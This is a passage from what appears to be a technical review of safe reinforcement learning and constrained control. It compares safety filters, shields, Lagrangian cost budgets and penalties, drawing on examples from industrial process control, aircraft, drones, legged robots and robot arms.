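| SAC without a filter | Second most | Level with the filtered agents | Most | Below the rollout-based filter |
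| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Close to none |

With more training, CPO caught up with the other methods on Goal, and with SAC and the value-based filter on Circle. It also used smaller networks, with 64 units per hidden layer against 256 for the others. Its low returns at the cut-off are therefore poor evidence that safety budgets work badly.

The comparison with SAC matters more, but this SAC agent also had an incentive to avoid violations. Its run ended as soon as it broke a limit, which works like a penalty, and its violations levelled off as it learned. An agent also had little to gain from a violation in either of Oh and colleagues' tasks. On Circle, the ideal path lay entirely inside the wall, whereas the one in Tomilin and colleagues' circling task crossed the boundary. The experiment showed that filtering did not harm learning in these tasks, but it could not show how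 much return an agent loses by following a safety rule when breaking the rule would increase its return.

Filtering helped more on Circle than on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent exploring Circle tends to hit the wall because it earns more reward by driving fast near the circle's edge. The filter prevents those collisions, so more of the agent's experience comes from useful driving. On Goal, the shortest route to the target often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter has fewer collisions to prevent. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the value-based filter also reduced collisions on Circle, yet its agent only matched SAC.

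The filters also needed training. The safety policy took two million steps to train, 20 times as many as the agents had on Goal, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. One filter can serve many tasks as long as the car and its hazards stay the same, so it doesn't have to be retrained for each task. The researchers also tried several safety thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations, which may make its results look slightly better than they should.

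### Running closer to a limit

In a chemical plant or refinery, the most profitable operating point often lies where several constraints meet. In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) write that the optimal control theory of the 1960s had little effect on those industries partly because it generally did not deal with constraints. In the 1970s, engineers in industry developed model predictive control, which handles them.

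Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control* explains the profit using a furnace that heats the feed to a chemical reactor. The reaction works better at higher temperatures, but the furnace tubes have a temperature limit. Because the temperature fluctuates, operators have to aim below the limit.

Suppose the limit is 100 degrees and the temperature has a standard deviation of 2. With a margin of three standard deviations, the set-point is 100 − 3 × 2 = 94. If better control halves the standard deviation to 1, the same rule gives 100 − 3 × 1 = 97. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the temperature exceeds the limit about 0.13% of the time in both cases, so the plant can run three degrees hotter at no extra risk. The owner could also leave the set-point at 94 and use the whole improvement to reduce the risk of exceeding the limit.

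Jacques Richalet and colleagues, who published the first descriptions of industrial predictive control, made the same point in the 1970s. Qin and Badgwell recount their argument that steadier control brings little benefit by itself, and that the money comes from moving the set-point towards the limit. Richalet's group reported a gain of $150,000 a year from one refinery column, which produced more of a valuable light product, and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns in a PVC plant.

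In all these cases, the plant's limit stays the same. A furnace with stronger tubes could run even hotter, as the subset argument implies. The benefit comes from a controller that keeps the plant within the same limit with a smaller margin. This is partly due to better control in general, since anything that reduces fluctuations allows a smaller margin.

*Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022) simulated a process whose best operating point lay exactly on the lower limits of two variables. Raising those limits by three standard deviations moved them from 1 to 1.05 and from 500 to about 502.5. The variables then fell below the original limits 0.10% and 0.20% of the time, close to the predicted 0.125%.

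A safety margin reduces performance even less when the process only occasionally reaches its limit. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a laser controller that had to keep a surface below 800 K. Its model sometimes predicted temperatures that were too low, so the controller used a limit of 787 K. On a spiral path, the temperature peaked at 799.5 K, so the controller needed almost all of the 13 K margin. Average laser power changed by less than 0.5% across the three test paths because the tighter limit only cut off the peaks. On a diagonal path, however, the controller had to make larger power adjustments, averaging 0.79 W per step instead of 0.58 W.

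Controllers can also reduce a margin as they learn. In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a controller improved its model of a batch process after every batch. Its constraints accounted for the model's uncertainty, so it started cautiously and acted more aggressively as the uncertainty shrank. It eventually operated much like a controller that had the full model from the start. A version that constrained only the average prediction severely violated both safety and quality limits in the first batch.

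A plant with explicit limits does not always reach the best operating point those limits permit. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) found that a safety margin often kept the process away from that point. Without the margin, the controller usually got closer but broke the limits more often.

The right margin may depend on how serious a violation would be. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) studied the production of a therapeutic antibody. The ideal share of one sugar pattern on the molecules was 35%, which was also the lowest share allowed. A predictive filter made violations less severe, but they remained frequent because the filter could not predict disturbances and its model was imperfect. The researchers therefore added a margin and judged it by the combined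 penalty for violations and for operating away from 35%. This treats the limit as a soft constraint, which is more suitable for maintaining product quality than for preventing an explosion.

A plant may be able to use a learning controller only if the controller has explicit constraints. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, including during training. Standard reinforcement learning cannot guarantee this, which the survey describes as a significant barrier to its adoption. If a plant would reject a learning controller without constraints, the fair comparison is between the constrained version and the older controller the plant would otherwise keep.

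### Limits that exist whether or not anyone states them

Some limits are physical. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, so a controller gains nothing by ignoring that limit. In *Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Operational Constraints*, Boeing engineers Menner and Lavretsky (2026) use two simulations of an aircraft's pitch control to show the difference between a physical limit and a rule.

Their basic controller adds up its tracking error over time, so that even a small persistent error eventually produces a correction. In the first simulation, the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, could move only 6 degrees either way. When the software simply cut larger commands down to that limit, the controller kept adding up an error it could not correct, a problem called *wind-up*. The total then had to run down before the controller could respond properly to a new command,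 and the aircraft lagged behind the command for about six seconds. With the limit built into the controller, the software changed the command to one the aircraft could follow, and no wind-up occurred.

In the second simulation the elevator could move 10 degrees, but the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had to stay within 5 degrees. The basic controller exceeded that limit to follow the command. The new one stayed within it but tracked the command inaccurately for about seven seconds. Stating the elevator limit removed no options, since no controller could have exceeded it. The angle-of-attack limit ruled out motion that was physically possible, and tracking got worse, as the subset argument predicts.

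### Behaviour built from constraints

Robots that work unattended for months have to keep their batteries charged and avoid damage before they can do anything else. Egerstedt argues in *Constraint-Based Control Design for Long Duration Autonomy* that survival should take priority over optimal performance on such long deployments. Some methods combine energy use and task performance in one score, but they need careful tuning to prevent robots from draining their batteries for a short-term gain.

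Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, instead write the task itself as a constraint. Their robots do nothing unless a constraint makes them move. At each moment, a robot solves

minimise ‖u‖² + δ²,

subject to −(∂J/∂x)·u ≥ −α(−J(x)) − δ, and to the energy and collision constraints.

Here u is the robot's velocity, and J measures how far the task is from completion. The function α sets how fast J must fall, and the slack δ lets the robot progress more slowly than that. The energy and collision constraints have no slack, so they take priority over the task.

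Suppose a robot on a line is 2 m from its target, with J = x² and α(s) = s. Then J = 4 and its slope is 4, so the task constraint becomes −4u ≥ 4 − δ. The optimal solution is to move towards the target at about 0.94 m/s with a slack of about 0.24. If a nearby obstacle limits the robot to 0.5 m/s, the slack rises to 2 and the robot continues more slowly. At the target J is zero, so the robot can satisfy the task constraint by standing still.

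Notomista and Egerstedt tested the method on small wheeled robots. Six of them formed a hexagon in one experiment and spread out to cover a rectangular area in another. In a longer test, six robots covered the area while avoiding two moving robots and returning to charging stations. The researchers simulated the batteries so that each robot would recharge twice, and no battery fell below its minimum charge.

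The tests show that the method works, but they do not show that it performs better than a conventional controller, because they did not include one. The task constraint is an ordinary objective rewritten as a constraint. Notomista and Egerstedt prove that, like standard gradient descent, it leads the robots to a point where small movements no longer reduce J. With a suitable α, they reach it in finite time. The practical advantage is that a designer can add a survival rule and give it priority without finding new weights.

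The rules still have to be designed to work together. A robot that reserves enough energy for a straight trip to its charger may run out if it has to go around an obstacle. In *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control*, Niu, Nasif and Notomista (2026) therefore calculate the energy needed for a route that also satisfies the safety constraint. Their planner applies the same barrier condition as the controller, so it doesn't need an extra-wide margin around obstacles, which would lengthen the routes.

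Robots can also enlarge their safe sets by working together. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a framework that pairs robots with different ways of moving and combines their control barrier functions. Each robot can then safely enter states it could not have reached alone.

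## The case for penalties in place of hard constraints

A filter can block a dangerous action only if engineers have given it a model of the danger, and for some machines they have no good model. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robot arms that work from camera images, notes that control barrier functions need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical in open-ended surroundings. Engineers can instead train such a robot with penalties for unsafe behaviour, or a limit on how much is allowed, without overriding its actions. This training requires only a signal that something unsafe has happened.

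Penalties also leave the learner free to explore. *CaT* (2024) trained simulated four-legged robots by ending runs at random when they broke a limit. A version that enforced every limit strictly learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and never gets useful feedback. The strict version cut off learning instead of correcting actions as a filter would, so the result is weak evidence against filters, but it shows that an agent may need to break limits while learning a good policy.

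A machine may also have to work without its filter. The simulated drone that had trained with a filter flew very badly once Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. An agent that learns from penalties has to make its own policy safe, and in a study of 880 agents, the penalised ones did best. Such an agent also avoids the extra calculations that many filters perform at every step. Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, count these calculations among the drawbacks of correcting actions at run time.

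### A budget for average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a safety cost, which is never negative, along with its reward at each step. If J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. A common approach uses the *Lagrangian*, which combines the two signals:

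L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed multiplier λ, the agent only has to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost, which any standard learning algorithm can attempt. The program then adjusts λ, in effect searching for the constraint's shadow price. After a batch of runs with average cost C, it sets

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

where α is a step size. *SafeDojo* uses d = 0.2 and α = 0.05. If λ is 0.2 and the average cost is 0.5, λ rises to 0.215 and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. If the average cost is 0.1, λ falls to 0.195 and the agent can concentrate more on its task. An ordinary fixed penalty is the same method with α set to zero.

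### What the budget allows on a single run

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which an agent with a cost budget of 0.5 chooses between a rewarding action that has a cost and another that has no cost. The best policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but a run in which it takes the costly action can exceed the budget. A conventional shield would block that action every time and lose the reward.

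The standard budget of 25 in Safety Gymnasium limits the average cost, so it allows a cost of 25 on every run, or a cost of 250 on one run in ten and none on the others. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) recommends positive budgets for quantities such as battery use or wear, and a budget of zero where any violation would be catastrophic. Because costs can't be negative, an average of zero means the probability of a violation is zero.

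Lagrangian methods only aim to meet even these average limits. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that such methods don't guarantee safety during training or in the finished policy.

### When a penalty gives the same answer as a limit

In some problems a penalty reproduces a hard limit exactly. The earlier cart scored v − 0.1v² at speed v, and the limit v ≤ 3 had a shadow price of 0.4. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty that subtracts more than 0.4 from the score for each unit of speed above 3, going faster than 3 lowers the score, so the cart's best speed is still exactly 3. Mathematicians call this an *exact penalty*.

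A quadratic penalty, k(v − 3)² for speeds above 3, behaves differently. Its slope is zero at the limit, so the first small excess is almost free. Setting the derivative of the penalised score to zero gives

v = 3 + 0.4 / (0.2 + 2k).

The excess shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. Designers also often penalize the whole quantity rather than just the excess, for example by subtracting a multiple of the speed itself. The table gives the cart's best speed under each kind of penalty.

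| Weight | Charge on all speed | Charge on speed above 3 | Quadratic charge above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 3.40 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3.02 |

A penalty on all speed works only if the weight is exactly right. If the weight is too high, the cart slows down more than the rule requires and eventually stops. A linear penalty on only the speed above the limit works for any weight of 0.4 or more, so a designer who doesn't know this threshold can choose a large weight. P3O, a learning algorithm, applies this idea with a linear penalty that switches off once the agent meets the constraint.

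### Why the right weight is hard to find

Simple calculus gives the cart's weight, but a learning agent usually has no formula for its return, and the right weight depends on how its surroundings respond to its actions. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that Lagrangian methods are still sound in principle. For any λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget loses nothing from the penalty term. They showed that the *duality gap*, the difference between the lowest of these maximums over all λ and the best return within the budget, is zero.

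The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Any mixture of two policies' shares also belongs to some policy, often one that chooses its actions partly at random. The curve of best return against budget is therefore concave, so at every point a straight line can touch it without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the right penalty weight λ for that budget.

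The theorem assumes bounded rewards and at least one policy whose average cost is strictly below the budget. No policy can have an average cost below zero, so a budget of zero never satisfies this condition. The theorem also doesn't specify which weight to use. Paternain and colleagues warn that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost of the resulting policy, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

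Sometimes even the right weight is not enough. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in a central area, R₀. From R₀ it has to move to one of the regions, where it can stay or go back. Suppose it earns 1 point for each step in R₀ and λ₁ or λ₂ points for each step in R₁ or R₂:

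- If both weights are below 1, it returns to R₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there.
- If either weight is above 1, it stays for ever in the region with the higher weight.
- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives it no reason to choose the right one.

The duality gap is still zero, because the theorem is about the best achievable return. At the right weights, the required policy scores the same as all the others.

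Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers while the robot works. A region's multiplier rises while the robot neglects that region, until the robot goes there. In a larger simulation with four regions, all 100 runs met the required shares of time. This method suits a patrol robot, which can make up for a missed visit later, but it doesn't suit a limit on collisions, because a crash can't be undone by driving carefully afterwards.

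Another problem is that the duality gap can be positive when the model is uncertain. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example with two states and two actions in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. They require a policy to meet its constraints under the worst model in a given range, and they judge its return by the worst case too. Lagrangian methods may still find a good policy in such problems, but the 2019 theorem no longer justifies using them.

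### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers of neural networks should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They object to weighted sums, such as the one in the table that penalises all speed, but not to methods that penalise only violations.

In one example, no fixed penalty weight gives the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x, for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees, where the cosine is 0.87. A designer who instead minimises cos x + c·sin x, where c is the weight, gets 90 degrees for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for any c above 1, which is stricter than necessary. The Lagrangian method found the right angle at every limit tested, but only with damped updates to the multiplier,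 which otherwise oscillated.

This is consistent with the zero-gap theorem, which allows policies to act at random. A policy that picks 0 or 90 degrees with equal probability has an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. It meets the limit on average but breaks it half the time. The theorem depends on policies being free to randomise, which is a reason not to rely on it for hard safety limits.

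Ramirez and colleagues also compared how hard the two methods are to tune. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude. None of the values brought the classifier within one percentage point of the target when used as penalty weights, but 15 did when used as step sizes for a Lagrangian multiplier. The Lagrangian method was 84% accurate at the target, while the penalty that came closest to it gave 74%. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. In another test, a network had to set at least half of its parameters to zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. Each Lagrangian run took about 5% longer than a penalised run in the first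 test and under 2% longer in the second.

Their last argument is about accountability. If a team raises a safety limit from 1% to 2%, anyone can see that it has relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss several objections to constrained training. A penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and a network that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalised network can also break the limit on new data, and that an acceptable compromise may not meet a requirement. Their case for choosing a stated limit over a fixed weight is persuasive, but it gives no reason to prefer a Lagrangian method to a filter, since the Lagrangian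 method also permits violations.

### Learning with a budget of zero

Kanwar and colleagues tested whether methods that train on average cost can learn to avoid violations altogether. When the budget is zero, the average cost can't go below it, so the multiplier on the cost can rise but never fall. If the multiplier starts low, the agent may remain unsafe, and if it gets too high, the agent may become permanently overcautious.

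Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) often produces a policy that is safe but achieves little. It is designed to keep every new policy within a limit on safety cost, and when it cannot, it only reduces the cost, without regard to reward. Improving the resulting policy would usually require a temporary increase in cost, which CPO does not allow.

Kanwar and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, a method that calculates the largest reduction in cost that a small policy change can achieve. It requires each update to achieve 75% of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They compared it with 11 other methods on eight simulated tasks at the hardest level of Safety Gymnasium, which has the most hazards. They trained each method five times for 20 million steps. To calculate what they called the *safe reward*, they counted the return of any run with a violation as zero and then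 averaged the returns.

The table shows two of the tasks. In Goal, a simple wheeled robot travels to targets among hazards, and in Circle, a car drives around a circle inside a boundary. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are standard learning algorithms with an adjustable multiplier.

| Method | Safe reward, Goal | Runs without a violation, Goal | Safe reward, Circle | Runs without a violation, Circle |
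|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% | 7.5 | 99% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 47% | 7.5 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | 11 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 0.96 | 99% |

CPO was the safest of the four on Goal, but its negative reward means it mostly failed at the task. SB-TRPO made useful progress with fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, although the two methods' safe rewards on Goal varied too much between runs to rank them with confidence. But on a task that limits the speed of a hopping robot, CPO did about as well as SB-TRPO, and both were safe in every run.

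Nearly a third of SB-TRPO's runs on Goal still included a violation, as did more than half on a harder task that involves pressing buttons. Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety on the hardest tasks. Their comparison ranks methods that learn from violations, but it leaves out shields, so it does not show whether learning works better than filtering out unsafe actions.

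### Constraints in place of hand-tuned rewards

Engineers who train walking robots use average constraints because they are easier to set than penalties. The reward often has ten or more terms, such as speed, smoothness, joint limits and foot placement, and balancing them often takes several months, according to *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023). The weight on each term has no physical meaning, so an engineer has to watch the robot move, adjust the weight and train again. With a constraint, the engineer can copy the maximum joint angle from the robot's specification.

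Kim, Oh and colleagues kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into more than ten constraints. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot and had to adjust only one reward coefficient. The robots crossed difficult terrain in simulation and in the real world. Training took place in a simulator, where the researchers did not consider safe exploration important, so they used the constraints to describe good walking and not to prevent damage.

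Other work on legged robots partly supports this. *CaT* outperformed a penalty-based constrained method on both tracking reward and torque limits. *ECO* (2026) found an energy limit easier to tune than reward weights on a humanoid, but had difficulty adding limits on self-collision, foot speed and foot clearance that had worked on four-legged robots. A humanoid has a much smaller base of support, which leaves fewer workable movements, and cost terms of very different sizes can unbalance training. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes constrained learning on humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

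Learning on a physical robot is harder, because falls can break it. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the weighted reward but adjusts the weights automatically as the robot approaches a limit. It notes that no constrained method has yet guaranteed near-zero violations during learning. It also describes a six-legged robot that learned to walk within 20 minutes without falling. The robot was rewarded only for speed, and it needed no penalty or constraint against falling because its extra legs kept it stable.

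### Robot arms that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. SafeVLA (Zhang et al., 2025) frames the training of such models as a constrained Markov decision process. SafeDojo also uses a cost budget and a multiplier, but it trains the model inside a second network that predicts video of each movement's result, so the robot can learn from predicted collisions.

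SafeDojo compared these methods on a simulated arm that had to handle objects without touching obstacles. All started from the same model, trained on collision-free demonstrations. Two of the comparison methods, PPO and WMPO, had no safety cost. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, and WMPO also practises on predicted video. Another, AEGIS, left the starting model unchanged and added a filter based on control barrier functions. A *safe success* means the arm finished the task without a collision. The methods trained only on tasks with obstacles near the target, and the last column shows their results with obstacles farther away, along the arm's path.

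| Method | Task success, near obstacles | Safe success, near obstacles | Safe success, far obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| PPO | 54.1% | 39.9% | 43.3% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

Training with a safety cost raised safe success without lowering task success, partly because collisions in these tasks often knock objects over or loosen the arm's grip. The budget does not explain all of SafeDojo's lead, since WMPO matched SafeVLA without a safety cost when obstacles were near. When obstacles were far, SafeDojo and SafeVLA performed about equally. Even the best method failed to finish safely in almost half the trials.

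The adjustable multiplier, λ, made less difference than the theory might suggest. On one task, fixing it lowered safe success only from 48% to 46% and raised task success from 60% to 68%. The starting value mattered much more, with safe success at 38% when λ began at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With a step size of 0.05, an average cost 0.1 above the budget raises λ by 0.1 over 20 updates, which leaves little time to correct a poor starting value. Designers who use a multiplier to avoid choosing a weight may still have to choose one. The budget also applied to collisions that the network predicted, and the SafeDojo team cautions that meeting it does not show that the real robot would meet its limit.

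*VLSA* (2025), which introduced the AEGIS filter, objects that training of this kind treats safety as a soft goal and has no way to enforce a limit once the robot is working. The results partly support that objection. About 88% of the tasks the arm completed with AEGIS were collision-free, compared with 83% for SafeDojo and 75% for the unfiltered starting model. But the filter also stopped the arm from finishing many tasks, so AEGIS had the fewest collision-free completions overall. The SafeDojo team ran this comparison, and a barrier filter with more accurate geometry might do better.

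A learned estimate of the safe set may avoid some of these losses. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate from images whether the robot can still avoid failure. Training focuses only on the task when the robot can, and on recovery near unsafe states, so the two goals do not compete at every step. Across five navigation and handling benchmarks, this cut the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

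## Does enforcing safety during training speed or slow learning?

The three positions lead to different predictions about an agent that is still learning. If constraints reduce performance, a filter that overrides an inexperienced agent should slow its learning, because the agent sees less of its surroundings and gets misleading feedback. If constraints can help, the filter should speed up learning, because the agent wastes less time on crashes. Those who prefer penalties expect an agent trained without a filter to learn about as well as one trained with it, and to behave more safely when it has to operate without a filter.

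Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent trained behind a perfect filter can reach the best safe return, but it puts no limit on how long that takes. Learning was faster in some experiments and slower in others, partly because "faster" can mean fewer steps or less computing time, and partly because researchers test the trained agents under different conditions.

### How a filter can save experience

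An untrained agent spends much of its time in states that a competent one would never enter. Once the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, every action ends in a crash, so the agent learns little about driving well from the steps that follow. A filter keeps the cart out of such states. Könighofer and colleagues expect this to save the most training time when rewards are rare. They add that a shield can simplify the reward, because the agent doesn't have to learn a rule the shield already enforces.

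In November 2025 they demonstrated the effect with a simulated drone that had to deliver a package on a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone. The agent earned a reward for arriving and lost points for a collision, plus a small amount for every step. The shield treated the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held whatever that drone did. At each step, the shield gave the agent a list of safe moves to choose from.

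Over five training runs, the shielded agents never collided and learned to deliver efficiently in a fraction of the time the unshielded agents needed. The unshielded agents eventually learned to avoid collisions too and reached a similar final reward.

Avoiding the second drone was the hardest part of this task, and the shield did it for the agent. The shield also started with a correct model of the hazards, while the unshielded agents had to learn about them by colliding with them. The demonstration is good evidence that having such a model speeds up learning, but weaker evidence about machines whose hazards are hard to model.

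An earlier benchmark had similar results. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues used five learning algorithms to train agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated drone at a fixed point, training each agent ten times. The filtered agents learned as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, and earned more reward at the start of training. In both tasks, however, agents earned the most reward by staying near a safe resting point, so a filter would rarely have blocked a useful action.

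### How a filter can interfere with learning

A filter also keeps an agent from seeing what the blocked actions would do. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may stop it from finding the best policy. In their second demonstration, which added wind, shields that allowed a small risk sped up learning, but one that allowed no risk did not.

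Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, argue that conventional safety shields commonly restrict robots too much when they navigate among obstacles, so the robots receive less reward. These shields plan only a short way ahead and consider only collisions. They may also fail to find any solution when they have to treat several obstacles as hard constraints. The team trained a second agent to adjust the shield while the robot drove, balancing distance from obstacles against agreement with the robot's chosen action. In simulation, the robot reached more goals than with conventional shields and had fewer collisions than with constrained reinforcement learning. But the adjustable shield treats the minimum distance as a weighted cost, so some of the robot's added freedom may come from removing a hard limit.

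The timing of interventions also affects how quickly agents learn. Hamilton and colleagues compared filters that switch to a backup controller at the last moment with barrier-based filters that make small corrections earlier. In simulated spacecraft docking, agents trained with barrier-based filters had their first successes sooner, but those trained with last-moment filters reached a high return in fewer steps, probably because they could explore more before the filter intervened.

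It is also hard to decide what the agent should learn from an override. Suppose the agent proposes full throttle, the filter brakes instead, and the cart earns a point for stopping safely. If the learning program credits the point to full throttle, the agent may come to favour an action that would cause a crash without the filter. If it credits braking, it records an action the agent did not choose.

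Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield chose. Whether this works seems to depend on the learning algorithm. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as SAC, can learn from actions that another controller chose, but *on-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the agent's current policy chose the actions.

Hamilton and colleagues tested SAC and PPO agents on a pendulum task with a maximum return of 1,000. SAC agents that recorded the filter's actions averaged 985, about the same as the other SAC agents. PPO agents that recorded the filter's actions averaged 851 with the filter on and 307 with it off, while the other PPO agents averaged about 988. Krasowski and colleagues found that recording the filter's action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted an unrelated one. A pre-shield avoids the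 problem because the agent itself chooses from the safe actions.

### Action aliasing

A filter can also hide the difference between a slightly unsafe action and a very unsafe one, because it can replace many different proposed actions with the same nearest safe action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

In the earlier example of a cautious barrier filter, a cart 4 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s had to brake at 0.83 m/s² or more. If the agent proposes coasting, gentle acceleration or full throttle, the filter brakes at 0.83 m/s², so the next state and the reward are the same in each case. Suppose the best action is to brake at 1.5 m/s². An agent that proposes acceleration gets no information about this, because a small change in its proposal doesn't change the result.

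This matters for *actor-critic* algorithms, which train two networks together. The critic estimates the return from each action, and the actor changes its policy in the direction that the critic rates more highly. Engineers can add a filter to such an algorithm in two ways:

- They can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. An accurate critic then gives the same value to every proposal that leads to the same safe action. Its slope is zero in that direction, so the actor has nothing to follow.
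- They can make the filter the last layer of the policy. The program then calculates how much the safe action would change if the proposal changed. For the cart's unsafe proposals, the answer is zero, which again stops the actor from improving.

When an action has several components, such as the thrusts of a drone's rotors, the agent loses only the information about moving directly towards or away from the edge of the safe set. It can still learn to move along the edge.

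Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. This fits Oh and colleagues' theorem, because aliasing makes the best safe action harder to find but does not remove it. Aliasing usually does less harm in the first arrangement, because the critic is never perfectly accurate and its errors may leave a slope for the actor to follow, whereas the second arrangement always lacks this information.

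They tested both arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. With an algorithm that chooses a single action in each state, the two arrangements did about equally well on the pendulum. Treating the filter as part of the environment worked better on the other three tasks, where some agents with the filter inside the policy never learned the task. With another algorithm, which chooses actions partly at random and has a critic that estimates the value of states instead of actions, the two arrangements are mathematically identical and gave the same results.

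### Penalties that restore the missing signal

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty whenever the filter changes an action:

penalty = w‖u − u_safe‖²,

where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the action the filter applies and w is a weight. With w = 1, the cart pays 3.36 for proposing to accelerate at 1 m/s² but only 0.69 for proposing to coast. The agent therefore learns to propose less throttle. Once it proposes braking at 0.83 m/s² or more, the penalty disappears and the ordinary reward can guide it to 1.5 m/s².

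If the filter is the last layer of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not restore the missing derivative. Markgraf and colleagues compared two alternatives. One adds the penalty directly to the policy's update rule, which moves unsafe proposals only to the edge of the safe set. The other trains a second critic to predict the total of all future corrections, which can lead the agent into the interior of the set.

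The second critic worked better on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, where safe actions mostly also perform well. The direct penalty worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best safe action is usually at the edge of what is safe. In every task, at least one of the two matched or beat the simpler method of putting a penalty in the reward. But training took 3 to 12 times as long, and the main comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method.

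For the algorithm that acts partly at random, penalizing corrections greatly improved performance on the two balancing tasks but slightly reduced the return when the agent had to steer around obstacles. The penalty discourages an agent from approaching the safety limit, so it is less useful when the best route runs close to that limit.

### Learning speed and computing time on the drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested every combination of three measures when training their drone: a filter, correction penalties, and safe starting positions.

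Agents trained with filtering and safe starts needed about 40% as many training steps as ordinarily trained agents to pass a return of 200. However, each step took about five times as long (11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3) because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem, so training to that level took about twice as long on a computer.

Training with the filter takes fewer steps but more calculation per step, so whether it saves time depends on how long a step takes without the filter. In a more detailed simulator that included the drone's internal software, filtered steps took only 14% longer (16.4 milliseconds instead of 14.4), because the simulation took up most of the time. On a physical robot that acts 50 times a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds with or without the filter, as long as the filter finishes its calculation in that time. Training in fewer steps then takes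 less time on the robot.

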